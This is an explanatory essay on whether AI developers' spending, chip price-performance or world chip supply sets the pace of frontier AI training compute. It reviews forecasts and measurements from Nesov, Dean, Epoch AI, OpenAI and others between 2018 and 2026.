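# Do AI Companies' Finances and Better Chips Still Decide How Fast Frontier AI Advances?

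## The claim, the counterclaim and two ways of counting compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI, after SpaceX bought it). These companies need computing power, or *compute*, for both training and inference. In training, the developer creates a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to do work inside the company. Both happen on specialised chips in data centres, and researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

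Chips and data centres cost so much that the pace of AI progress now depends partly on money. Researchers disagree about whose money matters and whether an explanation of that pace should start with money.

One view is that growth in training compute depends mainly on what each developer can afford and how much computing speed a dollar buys. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues for this view. It estimates that the raw compute of training systems, the connected chips on which developers train their largest models, was growing about 3.55 times a year. Most of that growth came from companies paying more for each new system. Better chips contributed only about 1.4 times a year, measured by computing speed per dollar. No company can keep multiplying its spending without extraordinary commercial success, and once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. On this view,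 the world's total supply of chips matters less, because any one company uses only part of it and can usually pay for a larger share.

The rival view starts from the world's total compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many AI chips the world's factories could make and what share the leading company would use. He projected that world compute would grow 2.25 times a year and the leader's share 1.5 times, so the leader's compute would grow about 3.4 times a year. The total matters because developers can't train models on chips that haven't been made, and their revenue and capital have to come from customers and investors in the wider economy. A company can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not for long. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a deliberately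 naive illustration. If the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world's each year, they use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

### How capability follows compute

Both sides assume that more compute makes models more capable. The evidence for this is good, though the returns to compute diminish steeply.

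Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. After allowing for each model's developer and release period, they found that ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a score, which multiplied the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would reach about 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The first tenfold increase adds 19 points and the third adds fewer than 9, though each takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

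This regularity is loose for any single model, since compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809. It was much tighter for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to compute, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. This comparison covers two models on one examination, in a sample that stops in March 2025, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction.

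An examination also has a maximum score, whereas time horizon has no upper limit. The evaluation organisation METR defines time horizon as the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share nearly the same training methods and differ mainly in compute. Their estimate implies that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, so doubling the horizon takes roughly 4.6 times the compute. The fit was close across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the estimate as decisive, because it rests on two families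 and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

### One run, one developer, the world

"Compute" can refer to three different quantities, and arguments about slowdowns often slide from one to another.

The compute of a *training run* is the total number of operations it performs, measured in FLOP. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, what share of that speed the developer achieves and how long the run lasts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format that Nesov uses. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for three and a half months perform more than 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about Nesov's estimate for the largest models of early 2025.

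A *developer's stock* is all the compute the company has available at one moment, for all purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts different chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic so that they can be added up. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. These are chips OpenAI uses, but it owns hardly any of them and, like Anthropic, rents from cloud companies.

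The *world's stock* is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

How small a part one training run plays in a developer's stock surprises many people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute down to inference. Most of the other half probably did not go to the models that customers see. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent some $5 billion on compute for research and development, and only 9.6% of it on the final runs behind released models. Experiments, synthetic data and models that never came out took the rest. The two Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose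 stock-market filings allow the same calculation, came to 22.6% and 12.3%. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of the actual calculation may be higher.)

A developer can therefore shrink its biggest training run while its total stock of compute grows. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI has pointed out. Nesov and Dean were also forecasting slightly different things. Nesov's growth rate applies to the largest training system and Dean's share applies to all the compute a company uses, so both could be right.

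### Two accounts of the same chips

For a developer's whole stock, the first view amounts to this equation:

> developer's compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar

The second amounts to this one:

> developer's compute = world compute × developer's share

Both equations are true by definition. Compute per dollar is the developer's compute divided by the dollars it spends, and its share is its compute divided by the world's, so multiplying either ratio by its denominator gives the developer's compute.

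Epoch AI's round figures for OpenAI illustrate both ways of counting. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 amount. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Spending three times as much on chips that are 1.3 times better per dollar buys 3.9 times the compute, or about fourfold growth. The second method starts with the world's stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025 and which Epoch AI expects to grow at a similar rate in 2026. If OpenAI's compute quadruples while the world's triples, its share rises by a third (3 × 1⅓ = 4).

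Actual years are less neat. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while the power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled. The two can grow at different rates in a fast-growing company because a bill covers twelve months and capacity is measured at one moment. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's stock of compute from spending and rental prices instead of from power. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based 1.74 million above. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The stock therefore grew about 3.2-fold over 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method, and "about four" is a fair summary of both.

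The factors also affect one another. A commenter under Nesov's post objected that compute per dollar depends on chip designers' profit margins as well as on engineering. If Nvidia gave up most of its margin, a dollar would buy more compute even if no chip had improved. Another commenter guessed that data centres with Nvidia chips would then cost 30 to 60% less. Scarcity raises chip prices, so a dollar buys less compute. World supply therefore affects the first equation through chip prices, and developers' money affects the second because their orders pay for new production.

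The dispute is therefore about which factor is the *binding constraint*, not which equation is right. Loosening the binding constraint would let compute grow faster, while loosening the other factors would do little. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre called Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and for part of a second one. The money bought Anthropic a larger share of the world's chips without adding to the total, as the first view would predict. Epoch AI concedes that the leading developers' rapid growth does not require faster chip production while there is headroom, meaning compute that they do not yet use and could still acquire. It adds that long contracts tie up much of that compute.

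### What "decisive" means

A claim that a factor is decisive should be testable. The test here is how much slower capability would have grown if that factor alone had grown half as fast.

Growth compounds, so "half as fast" means that a quantity that tripled every year would instead have tripled every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.73 a year. Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple rule linking compute to capability. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the training methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also use compute, and they may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If training and experiments each take a steady fraction of a developer's research compute, the growth rates of training compute and of methods are both proportional to the growth rate of research compute. The time horizon's growth rate is too, provided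 that the relation between compute and horizon keeps the shape it had from 2019 to 2025, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

Applied to the OpenAI example, with inference taking a constant part of the stock, the rule gives the following.

| Factor that grows half as fast | Its growth per year | Compute growth per year | Slowdown in capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 3 → 1.73 | 3.9 → 2.3 | about 40% |
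| Compute per dollar | 1.3 → 1.14 | 3.9 → 3.4 | about 10% |
| World compute | 3 → 1.73 | 4 → 2.3 | about 40% |
| Developer's share | 1.33 → 1.15 | 4 → 3.5 | about 10% |

On these figures better chips matter much less than money, and the two views need not disagree about that. The table doesn't show whether dollars or world compute matters more, however, because it holds the other factor in each equation fixed, when in reality that factor would respond. If world compute had grown only 1.73 times a year, OpenAI could still have quadrupled its stock each year by multiplying its share by 2.3, provided it had the money to outbid everyone else. The frontier developers as a group could not have kept raising their share that fast for long. If OpenAI's budget had grown more slowly, most of the chips it did not rent would have gone to someone else, quite possibly a rival at the frontier. One company's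 finances can therefore be decisive for that company but matter rather little for the frontier as a whole.

The rule is open to challenge because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the labour of human or AI researchers, limits the search for better methods. When they added human staff to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding people alone changes the result little. They acknowledge that the rule would fail if AI systems could replace scarce compute with cheap research labour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a less than proportional effect, with limits on compute slowing growth in the time horizon "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

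Changes in compute growth may take years to affect progress, which complicates any test against the record. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if compute and hiring stopped growing, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its rate. If so, a year of slower compute growth with no visible slowdown in capability would prove little. Neither money nor chips may be decisive if better algorithms, automated research or deliberate pauses determine how fast frontier AI advances instead.

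## 2018 to 2024: spending outran chip improvement

From the late 1950s until about 2012, the compute used to train leading AI systems grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the next twelve years, it grew far faster than chips improved, and developers made up most of the difference by spending more.

### OpenAI's measurement

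OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez, drew wide attention to the change. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems released since 2012. When a paper described its model fully, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. They claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold range of the trend.

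That was the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. Moore's law would have given a sevenfold increase over the whole period. (OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records, so the early replies use that figure.)

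OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to using more chips in parallel and to researchers' willingness to pay for them, and less to better chips. Until 2014, most results came from one to eight graphics processors. Large projects then used 10 to 100, and from 2016 newer training methods let researchers spread the work over many more. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Amodei and Hernandez therefore thought absolute limits were far away, and they saw good reasons the trend might last several more years.

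### How long could anyone pay for it?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, examined how much a single organisation could spend. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments that preceded the final run. Compute for the largest projects was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

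Amazon and Google, the biggest private spenders on research, each had about $20 billion a year for it. Going from $10 million to $20 billion at that pace takes 3.5 to 4.5 years, so private developers would have to drop out between early 2022 and early 2023. The US government could hold on until 2023 or 2024 if it spent 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, as it once had on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would buy three or four more years. Beyond about a decade, the economy itself would have to grow tenfold a year. (Carey made a small slip in combining the two growth rates. Correcting it brings the private limit forward by three or four months.)

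Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware technology, a prediction Carey called bold.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, raised a different worry in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, he argued, then each unit of it had achieved less than they realised. He compared AI with drug development, where companies spend ever more on research without finding new drugs any faster, and nobody takes the spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had got by then. *On AI and Compute* (2019) replied that this depends on how well anyone can measure capability. If the measurements are rough, the unexpectedly fast growth in compute might equally mean that existing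 systems were more capable than they looked.

The tenfold trend ended long before any developer's budget ran out. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, just after the last of Carey's dates for private developers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost about $90 million, or about 1/220 of Carey's ceiling. If OpenAI's trend had continued after AlphaGo Zero, GPT-4 would have used several thousand times more compute than it did.

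Carey had described his dates as upper bounds, so an early end to the trend doesn't refute him. But something other than a lack of money must have ended it. If project costs had kept growing after GPT-4 at the 2.4-fold annual rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, they would have reached $20 billion in about 2029. By then $20 billion may not be much of a limit, given OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026.

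Garfinkel was right that compute growth would slow, but judging by GPT-3 and GPT-4, I think the results were less disappointing than predicted.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from making them bigger.

### A slower trend in a larger sample

OpenAI had fitted its trend to only 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123, going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled roughly every ten months. Large corporations had trained these models, with budgets that allowed far more compute than other systems used. OpenAI's sample began with ordinary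 models and ended with these very large ones, so a single line through it rose more steeply than the trend in either group.

By 2022, other researchers also doubted that the 2018 pace of compute growth could last. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, cited cost, chip availability and engineering difficulty, and suspected that a slowdown had already begun. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022) assumed that spending could not keep growing faster than the economy for many years, and examined when compute growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law.

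In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data. It studied "notable" models, which were highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used, and, separately, frontier models, which ranked among the ten largest by training compute when released. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth as 4- to 5-fold a year.

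One way to check that range is to project forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives between 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the time of GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI already had its GPT-4 estimate when it arrived at the range. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have projected growth of anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year.

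The cause of the slowdown in growth around 2018 is still unclear. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were tiny compared with what the available hardware could support. Researchers could therefore increase compute quickly by using more of that hardware, until runs passed about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. If so, the tenfold growth that OpenAI measured was a one-time catch-up. The size of the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute on simulated games, are included. Epoch AI left both out. Including them lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year.

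### How much of the growth was money

Separating the effect of higher spending from that of better chips requires the growth rates of both training costs and chip price-performance. Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs for 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. They counted the value the chips lost during each training run, plus electricity. By this measure, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, although the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), or 2.5-fold when calculated from cloud rental prices.

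Cottier and colleagues used a chip improvement rate of 1.38-fold a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), based on 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit arithmetic because it allows a consistent comparison between old and new chips. Newer chips often gain more speed in less precise number formats, so this rate is probably too low for AI training.

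Taking Epoch AI's 4.2-fold growth after 2018, the division comes out as follows:

> 4.2 (compute) = 2.4 (spending) × 1.38 (chips) × 1.27 (everything else)

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 4.2. Spending accounts for 61%, price-performance for 22% and the remainder for 17%. Much of the remainder may come from lower-precision arithmetic or better use of the chips' peak speed, and some may only reflect the different samples behind the three numbers. Even if the whole remainder is credited to chips, their share is 39%, still below spending's 61%. The uncertainty in the cost estimate matters more than how the remainder is assigned, since spending's share is 48% at the bottom of the estimate's interval and 74% at the top.

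"Spending" here includes running the same chips for longer, which raises the cost of a run without requiring a bigger data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of compute growth since 2020 to longer runs. However, its figure for how fast runs have lengthened, by a factor of 1.4 a year, would account for closer to a fifth. Runs much longer than a year look unlikely, so this lengthening can't go on indefinitely.

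In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, counted better algorithms as well as spending and chips. He tracked effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. One reader at the time summarised his breakdown as roughly 40% from willingness to invest more, 20% from better chips and 40% from better algorithms. (Aschenbrenner treated "unhobbling", meaning better ways of using a trained model, as a separate source of progress.) By that summary, spending contributed about twice as much as chips, which gives chips a slightly larger share relative to spending than the figures from Cottier and colleagues do.

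The same reader calculated that progress would run at a fifth of its former speed if only chips kept improving, and at 60% if only investment stopped growing. The 60% figure is probably too optimistic, because under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

### What ChatGPT changed

Carey had based his ceiling on private spending on research budgets that already existed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, frontier developers gained large numbers of paying customers and much easier access to outside funding. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) put OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024, growing 3.2-fold a year. By September 2025, investors had committed a total of about $62 billion to OpenAI and $30 billion to Anthropic since the companies were founded. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the hyperscalers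 quadrupled their capital spending between GPT-4's release and early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at an annual rate of roughly sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's new H100. Compute per dollar was nearly flat from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, so almost all of that growth must have come from higher spending, most of which went to Nvidia.

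However, the new money didn't clearly make the largest training runs grow any faster. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4-fold a year. That is close to the earlier rate, but the interval (1.5 to 11.8) is so wide that growth could have sped up or slowed down substantially. The new money may have sustained a trend that would otherwise have become unaffordable. It also paid for a great deal of inference, which training figures don't include.

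All of these estimates are now history. The table sets them beside the figures that Epoch AI published in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year, earlier estimate | Growth per year, late-2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4–5× (2010 to May 2024) | 5× (language models, since 2020) |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 2.4× (2016 to 2023) | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.38× | 1.49× (since 2023) |
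| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6× (2023) | 2.5× (since 2024) |

Growth in training costs has sped up more than improvement in chips. Multiplying the newer cost and chip figures gives 5.2, almost exactly the growth in compute, and attributes about three-quarters of that growth to spending. The two chip figures are not quite comparable, because the older one tracks the 32-bit speed of individual GPUs, while Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The newer gains also came in one jump after mid-2024, when most of the spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

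Spending has kept rising at individual companies. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4.

Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

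## 2025: the forecast that compute growth would fall to the pace of hardware

If rising budgets supplied most of the growth in training compute, that growth has to slow when budgets stop rising. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* works out by how much. It compares three generations of training system, two years apart, and extends the trend until nobody can plausibly pay for the next one.

### From 24,000 chips to a $770 billion system

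OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2024 xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each needed a system of about 100,000 H100s. As his example for 2026, Nesov used the site that the builder Crusoe was preparing for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, where he expected 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Year | Chips | FLOP per second, whole system | FLOP in one run | Cost of system |
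|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | – | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend holds | – | – | – | $770 billion |

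From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the system rises about 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year.

For the cost, Nesov put an H100 system at about $45,000 per chip, servers and networking included. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips cost about $4 million, or $55,000 per chip, but each of those chips is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The same speed therefore cost about $22,000. Halving the price in two years means that price-performance improved 1.42-fold a year, close to the 1.39 that Epoch AI had measured over a longer period. The bill for the whole system still rose from about $4.5 billion to about $25 billion, or 2.35-fold a year. (Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3 and not 3.55, because the cost figures start in 2024 and the system grew faster in the two years before that.)

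If the cost keeps growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, it reaches $140 billion after two more years, which Nesov called borderline plausible. After another two it reaches $770 billion, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Suppose, then, that spending levels off in 2028. Compute now grows only as fast as a dollar buys more of it, about 1.4-fold a year. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year needs ln *N* / ln *g* years to grow *N*-fold, so:

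> 2022 to 2028: 3.55<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2,000
>
> after 2028: ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

Compute would take a little over two years to double, up from less than seven months. At that pace, developers would not repeat the gain of those six years until about 2050.

Nesov argued that the second 2,000-fold gain would also improve models less than the first, because developers would run out of text. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small part of the model for each word. This saves compute but needs more data. He estimated that the 2028 run would need about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest disclosed datasets held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating 100 trillion tokens fourteen times might work, though imperfectly. He also doubted that training models to reason would compensate for the shortage.

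### How solid are the growth rates?

Three systems are a small sample for estimating a trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a larger survey, found slower growth, with the performance of the leading machines doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain takes more than eight years. The later fall to 1.4-fold a year would also be a smaller slowdown, with each doubling taking 2.7 times as long as before instead of 3.8 times.

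More recent data are closer to Nesov's estimates. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That matches the annual growth between the 2024 and 2026 systems in his forecast. Epoch AI also projected that Abilene would reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, compared with his estimate of 1.0 to 1.25 million. This was hard to predict in early 2025, when Bloomberg was reporting plans for 64,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units there by the end of 2026, which Nesov thought far too few for a training system.

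The forecast's cost estimates are less certain. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, counted another $15 billion at Abilene for buildings, power and cooling, which raises the total to $40–45 billion and the cost per Blackwell chip to about $105,000. The equivalent of one H100's speed then costs $42,000, only slightly less than the $45,000 to $49,000 he estimated for the 2024 systems, so most of the improvement in price-performance disappears. This method overstates the problem, because buildings and power connections outlast the chips and a second generation can reuse them. But a company building its first gigawatt site has to find all the money at once, so the financial limit may come sooner than the $140 billion figure suggests.

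### The condition

The forecast that compute growth will slow after 2028 holds only if, by about 2029, AI has not become what Nesov called a transformative commercial success. Without that condition, the forecast's cost estimates alone do not imply a slowdown.

When a reader asked how much revenue would justify the investment, Nesov reasoned from the size of the market. Today's largest technology companies bring in on the order of $100 billion a year by selling something mildly useful to nearly everyone in the world. If AI got little better than it was in 2025, the winning AI companies might earn a similar amount. A developer of that size could perhaps afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion of it for computing hardware, but not a trillion-dollar one. If AI got much better, the relevant market would be some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions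 of dollars a year, and $770 billion would no longer be absurd.

The reader wasn't satisfied, with some reason. Estimates of a future market are speculative, but investors can look at what last year's data centres earned before they pay for next year's. A forecast of investment should therefore include a revenue forecast that people can check over time, and *Slowdown After 2028* doesn't have one. Whether 2026 revenue meets the condition depends on the developers' accounts.

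Nesov wrote in the discussion that he didn't particularly expect a world without transformative advances through 2045, but that he couldn't confidently rule it out. Citing 2050 as his expected date for anything is therefore a misreading.

### Could cheaper chips fill the gap?

Several readers thought that competition would remove Nvidia's large profit margin once spending stopped growing. Nesov replied by working out the largest possible effect. A large data centre cost roughly $49,000 per H100, of which about $34,000 went on the server. If 90% of the server price was margin, which is surely too high, removing it would save a builder 62% of the total cost, and the same budget would buy about 2.6 times as much compute.

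At 1.4-fold a year, chips need 2.8 years to improve that much, so eliminating the whole margin would shorten the 22.5-year wait by less than three years. A later reply in the same discussion put Nvidia's margin at only a quarter of the cost of a whole data centre, in which case eliminating it would shorten the wait by less than one year. If margins fall before 2029, the contrast between the fast and slow periods could even become sharper, because the extra compute would arrive during the fast period and leave less for the slow one. Google, which designs its own chips, already had part of this gain.

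The margin argument is a weak objection because it concerns a one-time saving, while the forecast concerns a growth rate. Another reader raised a more serious objection, asking why the 1.4 figure for hardware improvement should hold if spending plateaus. Chipmakers have kept up the pace by putting ever more money and engineers into research. If sales of AI chips stop growing, the research budgets that depend on them stop growing too, and the improvement might fall to almost nothing.

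Nesov conceded that he had no mechanism to offer. He started from the trend in price-performance and adjusted from there, because the trend had held for decades even though nobody could predict what would sustain it. He added that chip research takes many years to improve chips, so the enormous spending of 2022 to 2030 might still be producing gains well into the 2030s. A third participant estimated the number from its parts, multiplying 1.25-fold a year from speed per unit of chip area by 1.1-fold from cheaper manufacture and thinner margins, and again got about 1.4. The reader replied that transistor density, the main part of the first figure, itself results from rising investment, though demand from mobile phones might keep some of that going.

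This objection makes the forecast more pessimistic, since a 2,000-fold gain takes nearly 42 years at 1.2-fold a year. It also weakens the simple form of the first view of AI progress, in which money and better chips are separate factors. If better chips are largely the result of past spending, then a fall in spending slows compute growth directly and, after a delay, slows it again by slowing chip improvement.

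### Longer training runs

Developers can also do more training on the same hardware by making each run longer. Nesov assumed 3.5 months per run throughout, but he expected runs to lengthen once a much better system was no longer about to replace the current one.

Lengthening a training run from 3.5 months to a year multiplies its compute by 3.4. That equals 3.7 years of chip improvement at 1.4-fold a year, a larger gain than the entire chip margin offers. Like the margin, this gain is available only once, because runs are unlikely to get much longer than a year.

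If training runs had not lengthened, the 4.8-fold annual growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI measured after 2020 would have been 3.4-fold, very close to Nesov's growth rate for hardware. If runs lasted 3.5 months in early 2025 and kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they would reach a year in late 2028. Developers would then reach the limits on duration and budgets at nearly the same time. They could make up for the lost growth by building faster or by spreading one run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Spreading a run lets a company train on more of the chips it already has, but doesn't give it more chips.

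### When would anyone notice?

One commenter estimated that a slowdown in compute growth in 2029 might not show in the models until 2031 or 2032, partly because developers need time to learn to use a much larger system. The commenter also expected chip factories to run short of capacity around 2028, whatever investors decided.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute, in which growth slows. They estimated that AI systems able to handle month-long human tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the past trend suggests. Like their rule, this estimate assumes that AI research labour does not replace scarce compute.

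### The same forecast from the supply side

The most useful reply to Nesov replaced his equation. Where he multiplied dollars by compute per dollar, a commenter multiplied the speed of a given area of chip by the total area of AI chips that the world produces, and then by the share that goes to one developer. For the three years after 2025 the rates were:

> 1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) × 1.5 (larger share) ≈ 3.4 a year

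This is almost exactly Nesov's 3.55, from entirely different inputs. The commenter then asked which of the three could last.

The share cannot grow forever, so its factor falls to 1. Production was growing quickly because AI chips took up only 5 to 10% of the most advanced lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI could take over existing capacity as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging (the step that joins processor and memory in one unit). Once that capacity is used up, making more chips requires new factories, and production growth drops to something like 1.3 times a year. Chips also improve more slowly, at perhaps 1.2 times a year. Compute then grows by 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times a year, and at that rate a 2,000-fold gain takes 17 years.

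Five and a half years separate this answer from Nesov's, and he closed most of the gap himself with a comparison from the dot-com boom. The largest projects of about 2000 cost $19 to 26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later each hyperscaler could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much, although many of the companies that led the earlier boom had disappeared. If the richest AI companies of 2050 likewise spend three times $140 billion a year, and one training system can absorb two years of spending, that system costs $840 billion. A sixfold rise in budget is worth about five years of chip progress. The date moves from 2050 to 2045, and the two sides agree:

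> dollars: 1.1 (spending) × 1.4 (price-performance) ≈ 1.55 a year
>
> chips: 1.3 (production) × 1.2 (better chips) ≈ 1.55 a year

Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s, with bankruptcies among AI and cloud companies, and then faster growth from a lower base.

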